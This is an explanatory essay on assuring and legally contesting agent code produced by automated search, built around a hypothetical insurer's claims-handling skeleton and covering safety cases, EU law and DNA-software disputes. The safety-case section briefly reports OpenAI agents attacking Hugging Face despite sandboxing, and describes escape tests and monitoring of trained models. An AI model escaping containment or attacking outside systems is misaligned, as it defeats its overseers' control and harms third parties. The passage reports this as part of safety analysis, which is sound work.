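Bridge and boiler engineers can often reason from tested cases to untested ones, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold five. Littlewood and Strigini say that software generally lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of inputs, so a program that passes a test may still fail on a similar input.

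### What a design reason adds

Suppose an engineer at the insurer replaces the length rule by hand. When the reviewers disagree about a claim of less than £120, the skeleton pays it, and it sends any larger one to staff. She writes down why. A staff review costs £60, and about half of all split decisions should end in refusal. Paying without a review therefore wastes half the amount of the claim on average, which is less than £60 as long as the claim is under £120. In general,

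$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{share of split decisions that should be refusals}}$$

A search could produce a skeleton with the same rule and the number 120 in it. The two programs would make the same decisions in every test. But if new software cuts the cost of a review to £30, anyone with the engineer's note can work out that the threshold should fall to £60. Staff at an insurer with only the searched version wouldn't know that the number was related to staff costs.

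An auditor can also check the note's assumption that half of split decisions should be refusals. That would take a few hundred split decisions, which is far less work than testing the whole skeleton on 30,000 claims. The note helps an auditor foresee a risk that old claims can't reveal. If people learn about the limit, some may divide a £400 claim into four, and the assumption will no longer hold. The calculation clearly covers only money, so it doesn't apply to a household that can't cook or wash until the insurer decides.

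Someone could later write the same note about the searched rule, and it would be just as useful for prediction if its assumptions were true. A machine-written note needs the same checks and more caution.

### Tracing code to requirements

Aviation has the best-known system for making engineers justify code part by part. Regulators accept DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect). It sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

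Most of the work is linking documents to code. Engineers start from what the aircraft system needs and derive high-level requirements for the software, then low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They record links in both directions, so a reader can trace a need to the code that meets it, or a line of code to the need behind it. They write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. When the tests miss some code, the engineers have to find out why, and may have to add a test or a missing requirement. If the code serves no requirement, they normally remove it. If it is there for another configuration of the aircraft, they have to show that it can't run by accident.

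The insurer's document-reading skeleton, with its idle safety reviewer, would fail this process. Measuring coverage would not reveal the problem, because any test that reaches an answer also runs the call to the reviewer. Tracing would reveal it, because the call must be matched to a requirement. The obvious requirement is that the skeleton must not return an answer the reviewer has rejected, and the skeleton would fail a test written from it.

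The length rule, "return the shorter answer", does not follow from "decide claims according to the policy". DO-178C uses the term *derived requirements* for requirements like this, which designers add without deriving them from a higher one. Designers must give the reason for each and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. A searched skeleton might have dozens, and the insurer would have no reason on file for any of them.

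The standard allows engineers to use reverse engineering to replace missing documents for older software, so the requirements could be written after the code. The risk is that engineers will copy them from the code. The requirement "The skeleton shall return the shorter answer" traces to the two lines, and the code would pass every test of it, but the insurer would learn nothing from it. The insurer would do better to ask someone who knows the policy but hasn't seen the code. That person might write that a staff member must decide when the reviewers conflict. The skeleton breaks this requirement, so the insurer would have to change the code or defend the length rule in writing.

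Linking each part of the code to a requirement is feasible for a skeleton of a few hundred lines, but it brings back much of the design work that the search was supposed to save. It also gives assurance only about the Python, because linking a prompt to a requirement doesn't guarantee that the model will satisfy it.

Even a complete set of links doesn't produce a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote earlier versions of the standard, which set no numerical targets for software errors because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". They object that the industry therefore requires a very low failure probability and then certifies software by a method that can't demonstrate it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical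 testing but acknowledges that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. In their follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry still collects little evidence on how well its recommended practices work. When an auditor compares a searched skeleton with hand-built software, the paperwork for the hand-built software may therefore look more reassuring than it should.

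### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that when we know as little about causes as we often do in medicine, checking that a treatment or a diagnostic system works matters more than being able to explain it. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain.

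A drug trial supports him. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. The rationale seemed excellent. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but the rationale also assumed that this would prevent deaths, and only a test could reveal that the assumption was false.

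But London recommends that regulators restrict tested systems to the specific tasks on which someone has verified their accuracy. Medicines also have two advantages over a skeleton. A drug's molecule stays the same from year to year, while an operator can replace a skeleton's executor model overnight. A drug trial also assigns treatments at random, so it measures what the drug causes, while a test on old records only measures agreement with what happened before.

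In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described the danger of using old records. In one set of hospital data, pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors had considered the patients with asthma high-risk and sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A model trained on these records would learn that asthma lowers the risk of death, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would endanger these patients. Testing the model on held-out records would not have exposed the mistake. Researchers found it because one of their models consisted of readable rules, and the rule about asthma made no medical sense.

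### An antenna and a circuit

In March 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. They carried an antenna designed by evolutionary search, which looks like a bent paper clip. "Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms" (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) describes the process. The search bent and extended wires in a simulator and scored each shape on how well it would send and receive signals at the angles and frequencies the mission required. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team changed the scoring and had two new designs and prototypes within a month. Engineers measured the prototypes in a test chamber and did not have to explain why each wire bent the way it did.

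Tests were good evidence here because the antenna has several advantages that a claims skeleton lacks. It has only a few requirements, and engineers could measure it across almost the whole range in which it would operate. Its signal changes smoothly with the angle, so measurements taken a few degrees apart are a good guide to the signal at the angles between them. The simulator applied well-established equations of electromagnetism, so the engineers had a theory of the whole antenna, though not a reason for each bend.

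Adrian Thompson's experiment at the University of Sussex shows how a search can exploit something no design document covers. "An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics" (1996) describes how he used an evolutionary search to configure 100 cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone without the clock signal that normally keeps digital circuits in step. After a few thousand generations, it did so perfectly.

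Thompson then fixed each cell at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. The circuit did worse when he fixed some cells that had no connection through which they could influence the output. These cells must have affected the others by some physical route not shown in the circuit diagram. When he loaded the same design into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. He reported perfect operation only over the ten-degree temperature range the circuit had been exposed to during the search.

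A reader of the diagram would have dismissed those cells as irrelevant. The tests were accurate for one corner of one chip within that temperature range, but they did not show what would happen if the circuit were moved to another corner. Python code depends much less on the hardware than Thompson's circuit did, but a searched skeleton could still depend on undocumented tendencies of its executor model, such as giving short answers when its confidence is high. The length rule would then work well until the insurer upgraded the model, and neither the code nor the old tests would have revealed this dependence.

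### A scheduling rule at Google

Google has used searched code in an important system, although it is one function and not an agent skeleton. A program called Borg assigns jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. If jobs use up all of a machine's memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no further job fits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code with language models, to search for a better way of ranking machines. They published the winning rule. It gives each machine the score

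$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take and $m$ is the share of its free memory.

For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free has both shares at 0.25 and scores −2.5. A machine with 4 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores about −4.9. It would be left with 2 cores and 28 gigabytes, and much of that memory might be stranded. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses up both resources evenly. This is a sound reason for the rule, and anyone can work it out from the formula without knowing what happened in the search. The formula also shows that a job requesting no memory would make the last term divide by zero. Old workloads may not contain such a job,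 so an auditor should check that some other part of the system excludes them.

Google's team preferred AlphaEvolve's code for placing computing jobs to a candidate that used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by reward, because the code performed better and engineers could more easily interpret it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it. As well as reading the code, the team evaluated candidates in a simulator with snapshots of past workloads, tested the result on more recent workloads not used in the search, and measured its effect after deployment. According to Google, the code recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. In another project, AlphaEvolve proposed a simplification to an arithmetic circuit for a chip. Google required verification that the circuit still computed the same results, because a mistake in silicon is much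 harder to undo than a badly placed job.

The scheduling rule is about as easy to assess as one could hope. It is one line of arithmetic with an obvious interpretation, it contains no language model, and a poor decision only wastes some capacity temporarily. Few skeletons will be this easy, so operators of the others need a way to combine partial design reasons with limited test results.

### Safety cases

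Engineers in dangerous industries weigh test results against design reasons in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as one way for developers of the most capable AI models to explain why they consider their systems safe enough.

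Using both test results and design reasons to support a single conclusion often helps less than one might expect. Suppose a design review leaves an auditor 90% sure that a part has no fault, and that any fault would show up in one claim in 10,000. After 89 passes, she should be only 90.1% sure. It takes 30,000 passes to raise this to 99.4%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining evidence from a good process with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. A safety case is more useful when it breaks the main conclusion into smaller ones and supports each with the evidence that suits it.

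In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed something similar for its own work. It wants structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. They therefore wouldn't apply to an insurer's skeleton, but their structure is still useful to an insurer.

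The proposal covers training methods that discourage bad behaviour, sandboxes that isolate the models, and live monitoring. The design reason for trusting the isolation is that several layers of security separate a model from the internet. The matching test is to have models from the training runs try to escape. Monitoring is meant to catch problems that both the design reason and the test missed.

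The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing describes the review procedure for the document in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Once the training team has finished its case, a colleague from outside that work looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the case's contents. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

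In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that implementing the whole list would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about enumeration, and a list of risks can omit the one that matters. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It had also learned not to rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, an incident in which a safety case based on the sandbox would have failed.

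### A short safety case for the insurer

An operator can make its safety case much easier to write by changing the system first. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends this for aircraft computers, because rigorous checks are practical only if engineers design for them. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Under those guidelines, a plant that needs more safety must get it from separate mechanisms.

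The insurer starts by removing the length rule from its skeleton, since neither a reason nor a test supports it. These lines replace it:

```python
if first.decision == second.decision == "pay" and claim.amount < 5000:
    return "pay"
return "Refer to staff"
```

The prompts and everything else the search produced stay as they were, but they can now affect only which claims the insurer pays at once and which go to a person. The main claim of the safety case is that the insurer may let the skeleton pay household claims under £5,000, on the current policy wording, before a person has read them. This main claim rests on four smaller ones.

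| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The skeleton never refuses a claim | The code returns only "pay" or "Refer to staff", whatever the model writes | No later program turns a referral into a refusal |
| Every payment it approves is under £5,000 | The code checks the amount | The amount comes from the insurer's records and not from the model |
| Fewer than 1% of its payments are wrong | Among 3,000 recent claims that it would have paid, staff found 12 errors, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.65% | New claims resemble these, and the staff judged them correctly |
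| The insurer will notice if it gets much worse | Staff check 200 payments a month and suspend the skeleton if five or more are wrong | The 200 are a random sample |

A colleague then writes the dissent. First, she points out that both reviewers use the same model and may share its mistakes. The insurer can answer that the test measured the two together, so the 0.65% already includes shared mistakes on familiar kinds of claim. Second, she objects that all 3,000 claims date from a dry summer. The insurer accepts this and sends flood and storm claims to staff until it has tested the skeleton on a winter of such claims. Third, she suspects that tired staff will refuse whatever the skeleton refers to them. The insurer has no evidence about that, so it records the problem as an open risk and assigns someone to measure it.

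The monthly check is fairly crude. It will raise a false alarm in about one month in 700 if the error rate stays at 0.4%, and it has about a 70% chance of catching a rise to 3% in the first month.

When the insurer replaces the executor model, the conclusions about refusals and the £5,000 limit still hold because they depend only on the code. The test no longer supports the conclusion about wrong payments, so the insurer has to send every claim to staff until it has repeated the test. The arrangement also gives up part of the saving the search was meant to provide, because a person now reads every claim that the skeleton would once have refused.

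## Bringing and answering a challenge

The insurer's rewritten skeleton no longer refuses anyone, but the old one refused the claim for the burst pipe, and the claimant still hasn't been paid. When she asks why, someone in the complaints department replies that an automated search produced the software and that this version scored highest of all those tested.

The reply is true, but whether it is sufficient depends on who is asking and under which law. Suppose the claimant lives in Ireland, so EU law applies.

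### Procedure and grounds

Laws can grant a right to challenge an automated decision in several forms, which Kaminski and Urban (2021) arrange along two axes in *The Right to Contest AI*. The first runs from rules to standards. A contestation rule sets details such as deadlines in advance, while a contestation standard "merely states that there is a right to contest" and leaves the details to later decision-makers (definitions quoted in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, 2025). The second runs from rights that guarantee only a procedure to rights that also state the grounds on which a challenge can succeed. The examples in this table are invented.

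| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A member of staff must review the refusal within 30 days | The same, and the insurer must pay unless a clause in the policy excludes the damage |
| Standard | The claimant may contest the refusal | The claimant may contest the refusal, and the insurer must reverse it if it was unfair |

An insurer can satisfy a purely procedural right without defending the length rule, by having someone read the plumber's report and either pay the claim or confirm the refusal. That may be all this claimant needs, but the same rule will still apply to the next household with a split decision. A right to challenge the decision on grounds such as unfairness would let her attack the rule itself.

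*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to prove its decision was fair, rather than the individual having to prove it was unfair. Who bears this burden matters more when an automated search designed the agent, because there may be no memo revealing a bad reason for the design.

### An explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the person has explicitly consented, but it must at least let her reach a human, give her point of view and contest the decision. Refusing an insurance claim very probably has such an effect, since the decision determines whether she gets money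 under a contract. The article sets no standard for when a challenge should succeed, so it belongs in the "procedure only" column.

The insurer can't easily avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a human signature. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, a credit agency calculated a probability and a bank decided about the loan. As EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains, the EU's Court of Justice treated the calculation itself as the automated decision where the bank "draws strongly on" it. Similar reasoning might apply to the rewritten skeleton, which refers doubtful claims to staff. If staff refuse nearly every claim it refers, a court could treat the referral itself as the refusal. However, *SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies.

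The GDPR also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that requires (case C-203/22). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated his credit as too low. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that he can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A firm that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

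The reply "The search scored it highest" fails this test because it explains how the insurer picked a program but not what the program did with her claim. Sending her the Python code would also fail, however readable it is. A better reply might be: "Two automated reviewers read your claim. One recommended paying it, and the other recommended refusing it. The system kept the shorter of their two responses, which was the refusal."

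That reply gives no reason for the rule, so whether it is enough depends on how one reads the judgment. On the more lenient reading, it is complete, because it describes the procedure and she can now dispute it. On the stricter reading, "principles" must connect her data to the result, and the insurer has none that do. The lenient reading seems closer to the judgment, which is about how a company used someone's data and whether that person can challenge the result. The word "actually" also implies that the insurer should not cite a rationale it adopted later. An honest answer would probably satisfy the duty to explain but cause the insurer to lose the dispute about her claim.

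The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is difficult with a skeleton because the executor model's replies to the same data vary. The insurer should first rerun her claim unchanged, with the old skeleton and model. If 9 of 20 runs end in payment and 11 in refusal, no fact about her pipe determined the result, and two households with identical claims would get opposite answers about half the time ($2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55 \approx 0.50$).

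### Article 86 and its dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains another right to an explanation, but this claimant can't use it. The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which for insurance includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Suppose, then, that the insurer has built a second skeleton by search to price health policies, and that this skeleton quotes a man twice the usual premium.

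Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, he could ask the insurer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article therefore "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR and may have a limited effect. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European umbrella group for consumer organisations, gives a more demanding reading, in which the explanation has to enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A search score would not be an adequate answer under either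 reading, because it contains no information about his premium.

It isn't entirely clear when he can start asking. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that the EU adopted in June 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, provisions without their own date have applied since 2 August 2026. He could therefore argue that he already has the right. The insurer could reply that the rules that make a listed system high-risk are among those postponed, so no system yet meets Article 86's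 condition of being high-risk. The insurer's argument looks stronger, but a court would have to decide.

Two Bulgarian references to the Court of Justice concern how much Article 86 requires. The first arose from a dispute between a phone company and a customer over automatically generated bills. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the EU, 2025) lists 17 questions, including whether a court may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm". The second arose from a dispute between two insurers in which an expert used software to produce his report. The Bulgarian court asks whether he must account for every calculation and assumption, or whether checking the result against his own experience is enough. According to EU Law Radar, requiring a full account would make proprietary software almost unusable in court, while requiring less would let licence agreements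 determine how much anyone can explain. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither reference could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

When automated search has designed an agent's code, the licence problem affects only the model that the code calls, which usually belongs to another company. The insurer owns the Python code and could give it to a judge.

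### What a regulator can ask for

A regulator can examine the design in more depth. Anyone who puts a high-risk system on the market has to prepare technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. The table compares some of these items with what a search loop produces.

| Annex IV asks for | What the search leaves behind | What people still have to supply |
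|---|---|---|
| The methods and steps of development | The archive, the loop's code and the meta agent's instructions | An account of any manual work |
| Key design choices, with rationale and assumptions | Generated descriptions, and forecasts if the loop required them | Reasons for keeping the parts that decide outcomes |
| What the system is designed to optimise for | The evaluation function | A plain description of it |
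| Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Nothing | An argument that a high score means good decisions |
| Test logs, and reports with dates and signatures | Logs for every candidate | A signed test of the version in use |
| Changes over the system's life | Parent links, if the loop stored them | A record of later edits by hand |

Automated search does quite well on several of these. Few teams that write software by hand keep a log for every version they rejected, and even fewer can say exactly what they were optimising for.

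The second row is the difficult one, because a provider could argue that "key design choices" are the choices people made, such as the search space, the evaluation function and the seeds. It would give reasons for those and add that the deployed version had the highest score. It could also point out that nobody gives a rationale for each weight in a neural network, and that the annex explicitly calls for a description of what the system is designed to optimise for, which suggests that setting an objective is a normal way to specify a system.

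A regulator could reply that the same item covers the system's general logic, which includes a rule for settling disagreements. Anyone can read the length rule and suggest a better one, which nobody can do with a single weight, so whoever approved the skeleton chose to keep the rule. This reply is convincing for rules that decide how much someone pays or whether a claim succeeds, but applying it to the wording of every prompt would be excessive. No court has ruled on the question, since the duty does not apply until December 2027.

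If the regulator is right that no one designed the rule, the provider can say so. It could write that the search produced the rule, that a named manager kept it on a certain date because it did better than two alternatives on 400 split decisions, and that keeping it assumes future disagreements will be similar. A regulator can check each of those statements.

The metrics row is harder to satisfy with a score than the design row, because it requires the provider to explain why a good score matters. If the search selected the health skeleton for predicting the premiums that underwriters used to charge, the provider has to explain why those premiums were right.

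Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form of this documentation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Omnibus extends this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, which could include a smaller insurer. Under Article 74 of the Act, authorities can also demand source code, but only when it is necessary for assessing compliance and when tests and documents have proved insufficient. Requiring tests and documents first is unfortunate for a searched skeleton, because someone reading the code can sometimes find in minutes a problem that months of testing would miss, as with the game controller that never called its model.

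### When a skeleton causes damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. It compensates people for injury, damage to property and loss of private data. A refused insurance payment is a purely financial loss, so the claimant can't use the directive against the insurer. But if she had a leak detector under her kitchen floor, and it didn't shut off the water because of an agent whose code was found by automated search, she could sue the manufacturer for the damage to the floor.

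Liability under the directive depends on whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, so the designer's intentions are largely irrelevant. If the valve stayed open during an obvious leak, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the design scored highest in a search. The tests behind the score might help the manufacturer if they included leaks like hers.

The claimant must present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, and the court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer that deleted its search archive may therefore be in a worse position than one whose archive contains embarrassing material. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that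 a defect is likely. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would be hard to use for a fault in readable code, since the manufacturer could have read the code.

### A challenge from the staff

An engineer at the insurer who dislikes the length rule has few formal rights to an explanation, but she can open the archive and run the skeleton, which is more useful. She can also object to a rule that is legal but worse than another.

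"It scored highest" is a particularly weak answer to her, because the score is for the whole skeleton and shows almost nothing about this rule. An experiment would give her a better answer. Suppose she proposes a third model call to settle disagreements. Staff who haven't seen either method's results decide 300 old split claims. The length rule matches the staff's decisions on 180 claims, and the third call matches them on 216. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the difference of 12 percentage points is about three standard errors, which is strong evidence for her proposal. If the third call had matched only 186, the insurer could reasonably have kept the cheaper length rule.

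The insurer may still ignore her. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* draws on research that treats whistleblowing, through official channels or informal action among colleagues, as a form of contestation. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a poor tie-break isn't a breach in itself. She would need to connect it to an obligation, for instance by showing that the documentation describes a review process the code doesn't carry out.

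She also needs someone who can act on the result. The National Law Review suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which requires firms to name the people who supervise their automated systems. The supervisor would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when to. The supervisor could not recall the reasons for a design choice that no person made, but could take responsibility for keeping it.

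### The DNA program that dropped data

A dispute in New York shows how much a challenger can achieve with access to code. In 2010, the city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, which estimates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a mixture from several people. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that the office used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 until it phased the tool out in 2017.

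*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* reports that for more than five years, courts refused defence requests for expert review of the DNA software's source code, even under a protective order. Then in July 2016, in *U.S. v. Johnson*, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant and admissible at least in a *Daubert* hearing, where a judge decides whether expert evidence can be used at trial. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that her protective order kept the code from the public.

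The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that discarded data in some circumstances. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* says that the discarded evidence could have favoured the defence. The laboratory had not disclosed the function, and *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* reports that it contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony, in peer-reviewed publications and at conferences. In 2017, Caproni lifted the order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code, as it describes in *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

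Reading the code revealed the function that discarded data. The published method made the function easy to attack, because the laboratory had told courts and reviewers that the software did something else, and anyone can understand that contradiction. Experts could argue for weeks about whether discarding the data was justified, since a laboratory might have good statistical reasons for ignoring unreliable measurements.

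If a search loop had produced the same function, Adams could have found it just as easily, but the laboratory might have replied that it never described the individual steps and that this version had performed best. He could still have argued that the step treated defendants unfairly, but not the simpler point that it contradicted the laboratory's own description. An operator of a searched skeleton should therefore publish a description of how the system reaches decisions before using it. A description as short as "Two reviewers read each claim, and a member of staff decides if they disagree" would be enough to show that the length rule contradicts what the operator said. A regulator could require such a description without asking for the design's history.

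A second problem at the laboratory was that developers changed the Forensic Statistical Tool after it had passed validation. Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) studied these changes in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*. The changes seemed minor, but the validation had tested a different program from the one in use. An insurer that quotes a held-out score for a searched skeleton should likewise have to show that the score came from the version in use.

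### Access to the code in *State v. Pickett*

The FST case helped a later challenger. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a commercial program for the same kind of DNA analysis. The defence wanted the source code for a hearing on whether the method was reliable. The company's founder objected that the program had about 170,000 lines and someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. In February 2021, an appeals court granted the defence access under a protective order. It pointed out that reviews of similar programs, including FST, had uncovered errors that earlier testing had missed.

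The court told judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, and how a protective order could safeguard the company's intellectual property. A claimant's lawyer could address the same three points when asking for a skeleton. The founder's objection would be weak here, since 503 lines take about 50 hours at his reading speed. Being specific is harder, because "the source code" covers only part of what happened. The request should name the version that handled her claim, the executor model and its settings, both reviewers' replies, the evaluation function, and the archived round in which the disputed lines first appeared.

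*Pickett* is a criminal case from one state, and a defendant facing prison has a stronger right to examine the evidence than a policyholder with a water-damage claim. Courts elsewhere might also decide that a good description of the procedure is enough, as the Court of Justice did for credit scores.

### What companies show to outsiders

Most current disclosure won't help someone in the claimant's position because it is aimed at the companies that build models. Developers of the leading models publish reports on each model's capabilities and risks, and according to the National Law Review, some in the industry have offered outside reviewers direct access. Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. An insurer that rents a model and uses automated search to design the skeleton around it would normally fall outside these arrangements, and a clean audit of the model's developer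 would not reveal that the insurer discards the longer answer.

An article in the National Law Review also proposes sorting systems by how independently they operate, as well as by purpose, and requiring documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build its successor. If adopted, these rules could cover search loops such as the one behind the hyperagents, though the article doesn't discuss skeletons.

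For now, researchers provide the fullest disclosure. The hyperagent team's public logs contain more than the claimant could get from her insurer under any of the laws above. To get similar records, she would have to go to court or rely on the insurer's own promise to provide them.

### Patching the rule and reopening old claims

Suppose her challenge succeeds. The insurer pays for the floor and has already replaced the two lines, so the rule can't harm anyone else. A patch like this is quick, and a reader can confirm from the code that it works. Speed can matter under the AI Act, because an authority that finds a high-risk system in breach may give the operator no more than 15 working days to correct or withdraw it.

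The patch doesn't help households that the old rule has already refused. Suppose that in a year with 40,000 claims, the reviewers disagreed on 2,000 and the length rule refused 1,200 of those. If half of the 2,000 deserved refusal and the rule was right 60% of the time, about 500 of the 1,200 refusals were wrong. Having staff read all 1,200 at £60 each would cost £72,000, or £144 for each wrong refusal corrected. Unless the insurer kept both reviewers' decisions, it can't tell which refusals followed a disagreement and would have to reopen many more.

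### Withdrawing the skeleton

Sometimes a patch can't help because the fault is in what the search rewarded. If staff used to refuse valid claims for water damage, and the search rewarded a skeleton for matching their decisions, the skeleton will refuse valid claims too. The fault will be spread across its prompts, its examples and perhaps a dozen small rules. Removing one of them leaves the others, and a new search with the same old decisions would probably produce the same fault. The insurer should then stop using the skeleton for these claims until someone has corrected the decisions used in the search.

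Withdrawal also makes sense when the operator can't establish which version made the disputed decisions, or can't test the repair. But it has drawbacks for claimants too. If staff take over every claim, people with simple, valid claims will wait longer. If the insurer goes back to its old hand-written skeleton, claimants will be subject to a program that matched the staff on only 60% of the old claims. The FST cases also show that taking a program out of use doesn't correct its past results.

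### Promises that outlast the code

The third remedy is to run the search again with a constraint, and the insurer may want a new search anyway when a better executor model comes out. But the AI Act gives it a reason to hesitate about redoing its health-pricing skeleton. Under Article 111 of the amended text in Eduverse, a high-risk system already in service when the duties begin stays outside the Act unless its design undergoes "significant changes". (Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) Editing two lines might well not count as significant, but a search that replaces the whole program very probably would. A provider could therefore prefer to keep patching an old skeleton even when a new search with proper constraints would serve its customers better.

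A new search may also undo what the claimant achieved. Suppose the insurer had promised her never again to choose between two reviewers' answers by length. The next winning skeleton might keep whichever answer cites fewer clauses, which would often be the one the length rule would have picked. Or it might have only one reviewer, so the promise would no longer apply. Even the lines that send refusals to staff are part of the current skeleton, so the meta agent could delete them in the first round.

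The promise therefore has to use terms that fit any design, such as claims, evidence and decisions. The insurer could undertake that *no household claim will be refused until a member of staff has read the policy and the evidence and written down a reason*. It can enforce most of this by moving the check out of the skeleton and into a file that the search can't edit:

```python
decision = searched_skeleton(claim)
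if decision == "pay" and claim.amount < 5000:
    return "pay"
return "Refer to staff"
```

The search can now replace everything inside `searched_skeleton`, and the system still can't refuse a claim. The insurer should keep these lines in place during the search as well, so that each candidate's score reflects what the whole system would do. It also has to decide how much a referral should lower a candidate's score. If referrals count as correct decisions, the best-scoring skeleton may be one that refers every claim.

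The code can't guarantee that staff read the evidence, so the undertaking needs a separate check, such as a monthly sample of written reasons. Other promises need tests from the start. If the insurer agrees to treat similar claims alike, it could run each new skeleton on 300 pairs of claims that differ only in irrelevant wording. If both claims in every pair get the same answer, the rate of unequal treatment on such pairs is probably below 1%, by the $3/n$ rule used for other failures. The insurer has to repeat this test after every search and every change of model.

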